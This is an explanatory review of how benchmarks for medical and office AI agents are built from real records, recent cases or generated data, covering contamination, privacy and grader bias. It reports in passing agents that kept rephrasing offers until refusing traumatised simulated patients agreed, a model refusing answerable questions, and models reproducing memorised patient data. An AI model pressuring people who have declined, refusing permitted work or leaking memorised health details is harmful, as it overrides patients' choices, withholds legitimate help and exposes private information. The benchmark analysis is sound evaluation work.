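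The overall score combines results that differ widely by image type. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each passed nine of the ten tasks that involve marking tumour areas on tissue slides, while no agent passed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks. An agent passes a CT task only if it labels every listed abnormality correctly, so an agent with a low pass rate may still have labelled many abnormalities correctly.

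One category of tasks avoids much of the trouble that CliniCARE-Bench had with its answer key. The developers planted errors in MIMIC-IV records, such as impossible vital signs and contradictory details about a patient, and the agent has to find them. Because the developers planted the errors, they know what the agent should find. But errors that follow a rule may not resemble the ones that hurried staff make. Opus 5.5 passed four of these eight tasks, more than any other agent.

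Some of the other categories convert existing benchmarks built on patient data, so the arguments for using real records and for reusing benchmarks partly overlap, as do the risks. Liu and colleagues replaced the identifiers of some patients and scans with neutral codes so that agents could not look up the source, and also switched off web access.

### What real records cost

Hospitals cannot freely publish their charts. Even the clinicians who reviewed CliniCARE-Bench's verdicts had to complete training and sign a data agreement before they saw any MIMIC-IV data. Chatrath and colleagues plan to release their scenarios and code openly but the patient data only to approved researchers, so most outsiders will be unable to run the test, although they can read it.

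Such restrictions lead researchers to use the few collections they can get. Chatrath and colleagues compare CliniCARE-Bench with 22 other medical benchmarks, of which they list eight as using MIMIC records and two as using Stanford's. Researchers can then mistake one hospital's habits, such as how its doctors phrase notes or which tests they routinely order, for features of medicine in general.

Privacy is a bigger problem when developers train agents in these environments as well as testing them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, further trained existing models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to improve diagnosis. This worked, but the models also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the US legal category for health details that can identify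 someone. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of potentially sensitive material outside that category, such as family relationships and highly sensitive diagnoses.

The 3,192 pieces are details, not patients, and one record can contain several. A well de-identified collection should contain few of them, but it would still contain much of the other sensitive material, such as diagnoses, which remain after names are removed.

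Records that many researchers share can also end up in a model's training data and spoil a later test. Li and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of hospital notes from MIMIC-III, an older collection in the MIMIC series, and measured how often they continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. The rate was 15.32% for Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on such notes, and 0.10% for Llama 2, a general model. The access rules apparently kept the notes out of Llama 2's training data, which is some support for restricting data. However, the rules could not stop people with legitimate access from building a model that reproduces the notes.

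How much a memorised chart distorts a score depends on the task. In CliniCARE-Bench, remembering the chart helps little because the agent can read it anyway and the verdict is not in it. It would help far more in a simulated clinic like AgentClinic, where the agent has to give a diagnosis without seeing the record.

### Cases newer than the model

Some researchers hold the stricter view that a test is trustworthy only if its cases are newer than the model's training data. Two medical benchmarks collect recent cases for this reason. Both consist of written questions, so a developer would still have to convert them into an environment for agents.

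*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gathers cases every week from four online medical communities, in English and Chinese. It keeps text-only discussions from 2023 onwards in which at least one verified physician replied. One model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. A second compares the advice with guidelines and medical literature, and rejects the case if any of the advice contradicts them or if the patient supplied half or fewer of the facts needed for an answer. A third rejects cases containing anything the original discussion does not support. Another model then turns the advice into grading criteria, about six per case, with points for including the right facts and penalties for errors. The collection has reached 2,756 cases. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 50 and approved almost all of it.

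These filters remove some of what makes real cases useful, because patients do leave out many relevant facts and doctors do give advice that departs from the guidelines.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from case reports that medical journals published in the first half of 2025, and its collection is updated twice a year. OpenAI's o3 model turns each report into three to six multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from the first visit to later treatment, and a second o3 agent criticises the questions until they are accurate and hard enough. After a further automatic check, 239 physicians reviewed what was left, which took nearly 1,800 hours and cost about $42,000. The best model solved 35.7% of the resulting 1,407 cases, and the most senior physicians did better than any model.

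LiveClin's cases are recent and carefully checked, but they poorly represent the mix of cases a clinic sees. Journals tend to publish unusual patients, and the researchers then sampled about equally from 72 disease groups. The cases also need replacing for each new generation of models, because a report from early 2025 is a safe test only for models whose training data end before it appeared.

### Why scores fall after the cutoff

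Both teams found that models do worse on newer cases. Yan and colleagues tested 38 models, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. Thirty-two of the models scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff than on the full collection. In a pilot study for LiveClin, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older case reports and nearly 10 points lower on reports published after its cutoff. Both teams blame a mixture of contamination and outdated medical knowledge.

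The falls in LiveMedBench are mostly small, and the largest among the 38 models was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2. Yan and colleagues compared the new cases with the full collection, which includes them, so the gap between old and new cases must be somewhat wider than the reported falls. They used the release date for models without a published cutoff.

The 84% figure is also weaker evidence than 32 independent confirmations would be, because the models answered overlapping sets of recent cases. If those cases are harder, nearly every model will do worse on them, whether or not any older case leaked. They could be harder if, for example, people now take simple questions to a chatbot and bring only the difficult ones to a forum. Average scores in LiveMedBench do decline for more recent cases, but either harder recent cases or leaked older ones would produce that decline.

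Medical guidance also changes. If a model learned in 2024 that a certain drug was the first choice and the guideline has since changed, it will lose points on a 2026 case even if it never saw a test question. To examine this, Yan and colleagues had six models answer the January 2026 cases with and without access to medical references.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with references |
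|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Giving the models references reversed the whole decline for Qwen3-14B but only about a seventh of it for GPT-5.2. Yan and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge causes part of the decline, but they tested references only on the January cases. If references help just as much with older cases, the improvement shows only that looking things up is useful. Their error analysis also fits poorly with outdated knowledge being the main cause. Among each leading model's 100 worst cases, gaps in knowledge accounted for no more than about 8% of the failures, while neglecting the patient's particular circumstances accounted for 35% to 48%. Those cases came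 from the whole collection, however, so the pattern might differ among the new ones.

Comparing models with different cutoffs would be more informative. In an invented example, model A's training data end in June 2024 and model B's in June 2025, and both models answer cases from the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. A's score falls from 40% on the earlier cases to 33% on the later ones, and B's falls from 44% to 41%. B's training period covers both sets, so its three-point fall suggests that the later cases are harder. The other four points of A's fall are related to its cutoff. They could come from leaked cases or from new medical knowledge, and to distinguish between these the developer would need cases on which the medical guidance had not changed.

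Wang and colleagues have some of the data needed for this, since they tested several models with different cutoffs on reports from different periods. But they don't separate the causes. The drop of nearly ten points that they highlight is for GPT-5 alone, and it seems to be measured from that model's best result on older reports.

A developer who only wants an uncontaminated test does not need to know why scores fall, because a case that appeared after the training cutoff cannot have been in the training data. It is harder to find recent cases that keep the disorder of a hospital chart. Forum posts and journal reports become public within days or months, but someone has already written them up for a reader. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue advise healthcare organisations to test models on their own workflows. A hospital that tested agents on last month's charts inside its own record system would have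 cases that are both recent and disordered, but nobody outside the hospital could check the result.

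## The case for generated patients, companies and accounts

Developers can share invented patients with anyone without exposing a real person. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) tested agents on healthcare office work with 50 invented patients, then published the simulator and tasks so that others could rerun the test. The main restricted part is a handbook of rules that includes anonymised policies from real institutions.

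New cases also have no published answers for a model to remember. They lose this protection once they are online, but a generator can make more. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) creates patients on demand to test agents that book appointments and refill prescriptions. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), changing one number replaces an entire fictional company.

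Developers can include as many dangerous cases as they like in generated data. A real clinic may go months without seeing a patient who has documented suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms but asks only to change pharmacy. Vatanparvar and colleagues count requests like this among the hardest for agents, which often process them without asking any clinical questions.

With generated data, the developer also knows the correct answer. Before writing any records, the generator can store for the grader the fact that a patient has a disease or that a thief has accessed an account. With real charts, clinicians might still dispute some of CliniCARE-Bench's verdicts.

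How closely generated records resemble real ones depends largely on how developers make them. They can write rules that generate the records, have a language model write the records while a program tracks the facts, or build one map of people and events and derive every record from it.

### Rules and published statistics

Synthea, an open-source program that generates fictional medical records, works without a language model. It creates a person whose age, sex and home town follow population statistics, then simulates their life, typically one week at a time. Each disease has a module, a flowchart with stages such as healthy, ill, diagnosed and treated. At each step, the program checks whether the person moves to another stage. Some moves depend on age or an earlier event, and others on a random draw, with odds based on published figures for how common the disease is and how it usually develops.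 Some stages add entries to the medical record, such as a visit, a test result or a prescription. The program then exports the full history in a format such as FHIR, which MedAgentBench uses.

Such a module could generate the woman with high calcium from the invented exam question. Suppose a woman in her fifties has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of developing an overactive parathyroid gland. If a random draw gives her the disease, the program records it in its hidden state and raises her calcium, but nothing appears in her chart at first because neither she nor her doctor knows. Two years later, another draw gives her a kidney stone. She goes to hospital, where a doctor orders a blood test, and the result is 11.6 because the program has already set her calcium level. A developer can stop the simulation there, give the chart to an agent and ask what is wrong, with the answer already recorded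 in the hidden state.

A patient made this way has only the features that the module's author thought of. If nobody wrote a rule linking high calcium to low mood, no patient in the simulated town will have low mood because of high calcium. Liu and David (2026) warn in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, a chapter mainly about training, that simulated data are usually clean and often lack the noise, variety and rare events of real data. They write that adding artificial noise rarely reproduces the full complexity of real operations.

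Generators can supply rare cases on demand, but only those that somebody has described to them. This makes them good for checking whether an agent handles a known danger, but poor for discovering dangers that nobody has listed.

### Language models with a stored state

Emails generated by rules are also dull. A language model can write a worried patient's message or a curt reply from a pharmacy, but it may not keep the facts consistent across thousands of documents. In a company, one system failure might appear in a chat thread, a repair ticket, a report on what went wrong and an invoice. According to *OrgForge* (2026), a framework for simulating company records, a developer cannot assume that model-written documents will agree about such an event unless something outside the model enforces that agreement.

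In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an office assistant becomes less safe as it stores more old correspondence, so they needed thousands of messages to fill its memory. They invented a medical practice with a set of characters and 13 storylines, including six that follow patients for a year. They recorded everyone's conditions, medicines and appointments in a separate file.

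The program then worked in batches. For each one, it found the active storylines, put the relevant facts into a prompt, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write the emails. It checked them for coherence and updated the file before starting the next batch, so if a doctor halves a dose in March, the April emails start from the new dose. The finished stream has about 4,000 messages.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a second stream of emails, about the same size, set in a university registrar's office. The researchers added people whom an assistant could easily confuse, such as Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston, or two siblings with the same surname. The emails include notes for the graders on which student is involved and what a reply must not disclose. People read every email in both streams to make sure it was harmless and plausible.

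### Why not use the Enron emails?

A large collection of real office email was already available. While investigating the energy company Enron, US regulators released about 500,000 messages from 150 of its employees, and researchers have used them ever since. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think the emails are probably in the training data of both the agents they tested and the models they used as graders. An agent might have memorized how a particular exchange continued. A grader might also score emails from its training data differently from new ones, which would distort the scores even if the agent had memorized nothing.

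The researchers still used some real Enron mailboxes as a third stream, because real mailboxes have bursts of activity and changes of subject that are hard to invent. One mailbox made the effect of memory harder to measure. The number of unsafe replies climbed over time even for an assistant with no memory, because the company was nearing collapse and the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore had to test the assistants on a fixed set of messages at different points.

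With those fixed messages, unsafe replies caused by memory generally became more common as the stored history grew, in both generated streams and, at a lower rate, in the Enron mailboxes. This agreement is more convincing than a result from any one stream, because memorized Enron emails cannot easily explain the increase in an imaginary clinic, and a generator's quirks cannot explain it in real mailboxes.

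Al-Tawaha and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that generating the data "eliminates this risk". A language model that has read the Enron emails could write one that closely resembles an original. Patient records carry the same risk, so Me-LLaMA, the medical model that sometimes continued real hospital notes word for word, would be a poor choice for generating new ones. Chen, Metelski and colleagues had reviewers check their generated cases for health information left over from real people, which would have been unnecessary if models always produced new data.

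*EmailBench* (2026), a test of office assistants, bases its company on Enron but uses 65 generated messages instead of the original emails. It also adds the calendar events, contacts and to-do lists that an email archive lacks. Having memorised the original emails is less useful to a model in this test, although the model might still recognise Enron from details such as energy trading and concerns about regulators.

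### One map for every system

Gruenbaum and colleagues, at the software company Eon, generate the facts before the documents. A developer chooses an industry, a company size, a business model, a set of business applications and a seed, which is the starting number for the random draws. The same seed always produces the same company.

The generator first creates the staff, including some who have already left, with managers, holidays and hiring dates. It then creates customers and assigns them to salespeople. Sales, support tickets, recorded calls and chat messages follow, and each refers to something that already exists. A ticket therefore comes from a contact at one of the company's customers, and a sale cannot close before it opens. The developers call the result an entity graph, a map of the people and things in the company and how they are connected.

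Each simulated application then shows its own part of the map. A sales call appears with a transcript in a copy of Gong, which records calls, and as a logged activity in a copy of Salesforce, which stores customer data. Both copies take their data from the map, so they always list the same people on the call. The developers have built simulators of 66 products this way. They name Synthea as the closest precedent because its realism also comes from published statistics.

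Code also writes the questions and works out the answers from the finished records. For the fictional company's internal databases, a language model designs the tables once from a list of business questions, and code fills them. The code plants some rows that meet every condition in a question and others that fail exactly one, so an agent that ignores a condition gets the wrong total. Programs that take deliberate shortcuts, such as skipping a condition or reading only one table, then try each question. If any gets the right answer, the question needs repair.

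A test question can have a correct answer that the agent has no way to find. One early question asked agents to match recorded calls with customer contacts, and the answer key matched them by an internal identifier. Agents could not see that identifier in the call-recording product, so even a perfect agent would have failed. The developers now check that an agent can get the facts it needs with the tools it has.

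They also tried to measure realism. One program scored 23 generated companies against statistics from Eon's operations and published sources, such as how rare urgent tickets are and how much business comes from a few large customers. A second program looked for signs that records were generated, such as customers called Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. Companies from the first version of the generator averaged 61.8 out of 100, and the second program flagged 55.2% of their records. After five rounds of repairs to the generator, the average was 97.0 and no records were flagged.

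The repairs clearly worked, but the scores are weaker evidence that the companies are realistic. The developers fixed the problems that their own instruments found, so a high final score was to be expected. They tested each change on a seed they had not used in development, which guards against fixes that suit only familiar companies but not against unrealistic features that neither instrument measures. Gruenbaum and colleagues concede that some of their targets are estimates and that a better detector might still recognise text written from templates.

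The results show the advantage of exact answers. Nine models each attempted 33 questions about a small financial technology company, three times per question. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini lowest, at 42.4%. Opus gave no wrong answers, but lost points by refusing answerable questions or finishing without an answer. GPT-5.4 Mini gave a wrong answer in 41 of its 99 attempts, which would be much worse in an accounts department than giving no answer.

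With so few questions, only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. The limits on each run may also have lowered the scores. Agents could make at most 40 tool calls, and each reply showed at most 8,000 characters, so scores on a question that required adding up every recorded call may have depended as much on these limits as on the agent's ability.

### One theft and its records

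A generator can produce bank records from a hidden event in the same way. In the earlier example, an invented customer's account sends three payments of $4,900 to a stranger. Here the generator starts with the theft instead of the payments. A criminal takes over the account at 14:02 on 3 March, and the generator works out what each system would show.

| Where the agent can look | What the generator writes |
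|---|---|
| Login log | Password reset at 14:02 from a phone the customer has never used |
| List of payees | New payee added at 14:10 |
| Ledger | Three payments of $4,900 from 15:05; balance falls from $31,250 to $16,550 |
| Customer's answer to a call | Denies resetting the password and does not know the payee |

The grader's file records the event as a takeover that cost $14,700. Every line comes from that same event, so the password cannot change after the money has gone, and the balance has to add up.

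The developer then adds two cases that look like losses to theft but aren't. A second customer buys a new phone, resets her password and pays a builder $6,200. A thief does get into a third customer's account, but the bank rejects his only payment, of $2,500, because the account holds too little money. The agent has to report how much criminals took from customers in March, and the correct answer is $14,700. Each skipped check produces a different wrong total, so the developer can tell which one the agent missed. An agent that calls nobody counts the builder's payment and reports $20,900, while one that calls everyone but doesn't check whether payments were rejected reports $17,200.

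The example also shows how knowing the true answer can mislead a developer. Suppose the second customer never answers the phone, and no invoice or message mentions a builder. Her payment was generated as an honest one, but her records now look just like those of a theft. An agent that reports the payment as suspicious has acted correctly, but a grader that checks only the hidden event would mark it wrong. In such cases, the answer key should list the records as inconclusive.

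Larger simulators plant crimes among thousands of ordinary accounts. AMLSim, an open-source program from IBM for research on money laundering, first builds a network of accounts and sets which accounts regularly pay which others. It then selects small groups of accounts and assigns each group a laundering pattern. One account may send money to many others, many accounts may pay into one, or money may pass through several accounts and return to the first. The developer sets how many accounts take part, how much they move and how long it takes. During the simulation, these groups follow their patterns while the other accounts keep paying each other, and the program labels every transfer that belongs to a pattern.

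AMLSim produces data for training and testing detection software, so a developer would have to add tools and a task for an agent, and hide the labels that mark launderers. AMLSim's main attraction is that these labels cover every launderer. In a real bank's records, a launderer who hasn't been caught looks like an honest customer, so an agent that finds one may lose points. But AMLSim's launderers all use patterns from the program's list, and real criminals have good reason to avoid patterns that banks already look for.

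Markets can also be generated. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses ten imitation web applications to test whether agents can wait for something to happen. One is a stock-trading site with invented companies, so no model can have memorised their share prices. In one task, the agent has to watch a chip maker's shares and tell the user when they reach $520. The ten applications share 100 invented people and 201 invented companies, bands and other organisations, so each person's profiles match across sites.

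Even in this simple world, the generated data unexpectedly made one task ambiguous. The task asked the agent to report any message about a failure in a site's payment system. The generator had added unrelated background messages, including some about an error on the checkout page, and an agent could reasonably suspect that the payment system had caused that error. The developers noticed this during checks and replaced the messages.

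### Invented patients and insurers

χ-Bench, also written CHI-Bench, is mostly about permission to pay. In the US, a doctor who wants to order a scan or an expensive drug often needs the insurer's approval first. In 25 of the 75 tasks, the agent prepares such a request for a clinic, and in another 25 it reviews one for the insurer. In the remaining 25, it calls patients who need continuing support, asks them to join a care programme and writes a care plan. It has 87 tools for operating 20 simulated applications, and a handbook of 1,290 documents to consult.

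Chen, Metelski and colleagues build each case backwards from its end state, such as a request that the insurer denies. A program picks the end state, and Claude Opus 4.7 then writes the chart, paperwork and grading criteria that lead to it. The model must link each required fact to a rule in the handbook. Automatic checks test whether the chart supports the answer without giving it away, and whether a reference solution reaches a valid end state. These checks cut 523 candidates to 172. People also worked through the cases in the simulated software, and at least one practising healthcare worker and five of the researchers reviewed each one. The final 75 are a selection from the cases that passed.

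In one of the harder tasks, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a whole-body scan, and the insurer wants four kinds of document. The clinic has the pathology report on file, but it is missing from the request. The doctor's note also doesn't explain how the scan would affect treatment. The agent has to attach the report, ask the doctor for the explanation and resubmit the request.

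These gaps are tidier than the missing fluid test in the cirrhosis patient's chart, because the developers chose what to leave out and the handbook specifies what to do about it. Cases that the handbook does not settle fail the checks and never reach an agent, although real clinics and insurers have to deal with such cases too.

The tasks were still hard. In the May 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 has since set a new record, according to Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record*. Two agents also tried to complete all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session, and completed 3.8% on average. They tended to open many cases at once and finish few. In another experiment, one agent acted for the clinic and another for the insurer, and none of the 23 requests went through correctly on both sides.

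The calls to patients are the best argument for inventing people, because no hospital should discover an untested agent's faults by letting it phone real traumatised patients. One invented patient is a 76-year-old retired teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder who at first refuses to join the programme. She changes her mind during the call only if the agent does five things, such as making sure that she can talk in private, and avoids seven others, such as asking what happened to her. Fifteen of the 25 patients in this group start by refusing. In 337 failed runs, the agent kept rephrasing the offer until a patient who had refused agreed.

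The teacher's twelve rules are only a theory of how such a patient behaves. A real patient might hang up because the caller sounds rushed, or agree because she is lonely. Doing well with the simulated teacher shows that an agent can follow good practice for these calls, which is worth knowing, but it cannot show whether the practice itself is wrong.

### How real do the patients look?

Language models left to invent patients tend to choose typical ones, and they can repeat stereotypes from their training data. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore use a program to randomly pick each patient's condition, its severity, and the patient's age group, sex, gender, personality and the kind of help the patient wants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then turns these into a full profile with medicines, insurance and a brief story about why the patient is getting in touch. The researchers warn that the profiles may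 still reflect the model's biases, for example by overrepresenting common conditions and habits of speech typical of English.

Licensed clinicians who scored a sample of 75 conversations also rated the realism of the patient profiles, which averaged 4.91 out of 5, and of the conversations, which averaged 4.78. Their complaints were minor. Some patients used phrases such as "crisis level symptoms", which few people would say about themselves, and one had end-stage kidney disease with no recorded cause.

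The clinicians gave these high ratings without real charts for comparison. Real charts contain copied notes and missing results, so they might well have scored lower. A plausible chart can also be too neat, and a reader who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that all the charts are neat in the same way.

The patients are also much less realistic as a group. The test has 1,200 patients with 79 conditions, and no condition accounts for more than about 2% of them, whereas a real practice mostly sees a few common complaints. Two thirds are complicated cases. About half are transgender or non-binary, because the program draws sex and gender separately. The developers wanted broad coverage instead of a natural case mix, and anyone who needs a different mix can change the weights.

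The unusual mix is useful because a sample with realistic proportions would have had too few transgender patients for anyone to notice a difference in how the agents were rated. Nine of the ten agents received their lowest helpfulness ratings when the patient was transgender. The differences were small, and Vatanparvar and colleagues leave it to clinicians to decide whether they reflect bias.

Drawing a patient's attributes separately occasionally produces an impossible patient, such as a pregnant patient whose recorded sex at birth is male. The researchers kept these cases, about 2% of the total, to test whether agents would notice the contradiction. Some weaker agents continued as if nothing were wrong, and GPT-OSS-120B's safety rating fell from 3.35 on ordinary cases to 2.67 on the impossible ones.

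### When one model writes the case and grades the answer

A model may do better on cases written by a related model. The two have learned similar patterns, so the clues may be where the tested model would have put them. The advantage could grow if a related model also plays the patient and grades the result.

χ-Bench is open to this suspicion. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the cases and graded the runs, the simulated patients apparently ran on Anthropic's models too, and the three best agents were all Claude models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by some of the 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI come from the companies that make the models, while OpenClaw works with models from different companies.

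| Agent | All tasks | Requests for clinics | Reviews for insurers | Calls and care plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 28.0 | 18.7 | 41.3 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 26.2 | 24.0 | 34.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 24.4 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 20.9 | 29.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw | 17.3 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
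| GLM-5.1 in OpenClaw | 16.9 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 7.1 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The paperwork results show little sign of favouritism towards Claude. GPT-5.5 did best on requests for clinics, and Opus 4.7, which had written the cases, did worse on insurers' reviews than GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1. Claude's overall lead comes largely from the calls and care plans, where GPT-5.5 completed almost nothing. A shared origin would probably matter most in those tasks, because the agent has to persuade a simulated patient and a model judges whether it used the right tone. But Claude models may also be better at talking to reluctant people, and it is not possible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

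Chen, Metelski and colleagues had a different model, GLM-5.2, regrade three of the agents. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, which cut Claude's lead from 7.1 points to 0.9. An agent built on GLM-5.1 also fell, from 18.7% to 16.4%, even though the new grader was from the same model family. GLM-5.2 may therefore be a stricter grader, but strictness alone would not explain why Claude's score fell the most and GPT-5.5's did not change. A healthcare worker who checked nine runs agreed with the Claude grader on 66 of 69 criteria, but all nine runs were by Claude Opus 4.6, so the check could not show whether the grader scored other models differently.

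PatientAgentBench has a similar problem. It has no fixed answer key, and two models grade each conversation on 102 criteria. The graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also ranked first and second of the ten models tested, with 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. They are strong models and might have led under any grader. They also gave safety scores almost a full point lower on average than the clinicians did, but a harsh grader can still score its own work more leniently. The researchers kept each grader's scores separately, so it would be easy to check whether each one ranks itself first.

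Changing the grader does not remove bias in the cases themselves. To measure that bias, a developer could have Claude write half of the cases and GPT the other half, and use the same human graders for both. Suppose Claude then beats GPT by 12 points on the cases that Claude wrote and by 4 points on the cases that GPT wrote. If both models gain equally from being tested on their own cases, that gain is 4 points and the real difference between them is 8.

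Some developers design their tests to avoid most of the bias that can arise when a model writes or grades a test for related models. Maldaner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the task scenarios for SentinelBench, but tested only models from OpenAI and Alibaba. In Era by Eon's comparison of nine models, code generated the records, questions and answers, and another program did the grading, so no model could bias the results towards related models. The drawback is that text filled in from templates cannot match the variety and mistakes of human writing.

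## How much remembered answers raise medical scores

Generated patients are somewhat less realistic than public cases, but no model has been trained on their answers. Whether they are worth using depends partly on how much remembered answers raise scores on public cases. For medical questions, the average increase is probably a few points, but every estimate so far is indirect.

### The arithmetic

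Suppose that a share *m* of a test's items is familiar to a model. It solves a proportion *f* of them, and would have solved a proportion *u* of the same items if it had never seen them. The unfamiliar items contribute equally to the score either way, so:

inflation = *m* × (*f* − *u*)

In the invented clinic used earlier, memory raised accuracy on the 40 remembered cases from 35% to 77.5%, a gain of 42.5 points. Those cases were 40 of the 100 in the test, so memory inflated the overall score by 0.4 × 42.5, or 17 points.

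The example above used a made-up value for *u*. In a real model, *u* can't be observed directly, because it is the accuracy the model would have had if the same training had left out those questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim could train clean versions of their contaminated models because the models were small, but training a second frontier model to settle a question about a benchmark would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore substitute the model's accuracy on items it seems not to have memorized, which works only if those items are as hard as the others. They usually have to estimate *m* too, since the largest developers don't disclose their training data.

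The formula limits how much memory can raise a score. If a tenth of the items are familiar, memory can add at most ten points. Memory also adds little on questions the model would have got right anyway.

### The same questions in three forms

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tried to measure how familiar models were with each question. In September 2026 they tested 14 models from six providers, with a smaller and a larger one from each, plus two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of their 3,076 questions, 1,273 came from the US part of MedQA, 1,000 from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and 303 from MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US exam. The other 500, from PubMedQA, ask for a yes, no or maybe answer about a research abstract.

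The first setting was the ordinary multiple-choice exam. In the second, the researchers hid the choices and the model wrote its own answer, which Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the answer key. In the third, the model saw only the choices and had to write the question that went with them. Claude then judged whether it had the same meaning as the original. Every PubMedQA question has the same choices, so the second and third settings excluded PubMedQA and used the other 2,576 questions. The main comparisons cover the 12 paired models.

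Without the answer choices, average accuracy on those questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 23 points. Google's two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. A model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses at random among four choices on the rest would score about 63%, which accounts for 12 of the 31 points. Ruling out bad options and recognising a good one could account for much of the remainder. Some questions also become unfair without the choices. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a kind of milk tooth, which has many correct answers if no options are given. The models also used about 2,200 tokens per question with choices and 700 without, counting prompts and answers together, so they may have reasoned less when they had no choices.

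In the third setting, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%. Models did better on the questions they could reconstruct. With answer choices, they averaged 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without choices, they averaged 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points.

### A rough figure of 3.6 points

If a quarter of the items are familiar, and familiarity raises the score on those items by 14.5 points, it inflates the overall score by 0.25 × 14.5, or about 3.6 points. Using the 7.4-point gap from the multiple-choice exam instead gives about 1.9 points. The larger estimate is more relevant to a simulated clinic, where the agent has no answer choices to pick from.

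This calculation mixes the strongest models' reconstruction rate with the average model's gap. The table repeats the calculation for five of the twelve models, using each model's own figures.

| Model | Accuracy with choices | Accuracy without choices | Questions reconstructed | Gap without choices (points) | Share × gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 25.9% | 10.9 | 2.8 |
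| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 26.8% | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 17.9% | 16.8 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 20.9% | 18.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 9.3% | 14.3 | 1.3 |

Across all twelve models, the result ranges from 1.3 to 3.8 points. For comparison, the largest drop Yan and colleagues found on cases from after a model's training cutoff was 3.99 points.

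The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because reconstructing a question is a poor test of memory. For example, all four choices in the invented calcium question are causes of high blood calcium. A medical student who had never seen the question could guess from them that it describes a patient with high calcium and asks for the cause, and a judge might well accept that guess as a match.

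The study's own checks suggest that this happened often. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 independently inspected 120 accepted reconstructions. Both rated 107 as inferable from the answer choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The prompt had told models not to invent patient details, so the inspection could easily have missed some recall. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Naming the source benchmark in the prompt barely changed how closely the completions matched the originals, and only 14 of 4,320 came near their wording.

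Easier questions are also easier to reconstruct. A question about a classic association, such as kidney stones with an overactive parathyroid, has answer choices that reveal the topic and an answer that most models know, so the 14.5-point gap would partly reflect how easy the questions are. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, the link between reconstructing it and answering it correctly almost disappeared. The odds of a correct answer were 1.07 times as high for models that had reconstructed the question as for models that had not, a difference that chance could explain.

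That result comes from comparing twelve models with one another, and all twelve may have trained on these benchmarks, which have been online for years. If they all gained from it, the comparison would not reveal the gain. The result would be close to decisive if some of the models had seen each question and others hadn't.

The estimate could equally be too low, because a model that cannot reconstruct a question may still have seen it. A year after an exam, few people could write out a question from its four options, though many would recognise it. Suppose that 80% of the items are familiar and that familiarity raises accuracy on them by eight points. The overall score is then inflated by 6.4 points. Accuracy on the items counted as unfamiliar is inflated too, so the measured gap is too small. Difficulty raises the estimate and undetected exposure lowers it, so the true inflation could be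 above or below 3.6 points.

Faulty answer keys provide a separate clue, because a model that has memorised a key should repeat its mistakes, while one working from medical knowledge should not. All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the published answer plainly wrong on 18 of those. These 18 cannot reveal recitation, because the researchers picked them from questions on which no model gave the published answer. The audit also included a random 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model solved, where recited mistakes could appear, and found no faulty keys among them.

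### Finishing a sentence from a case report
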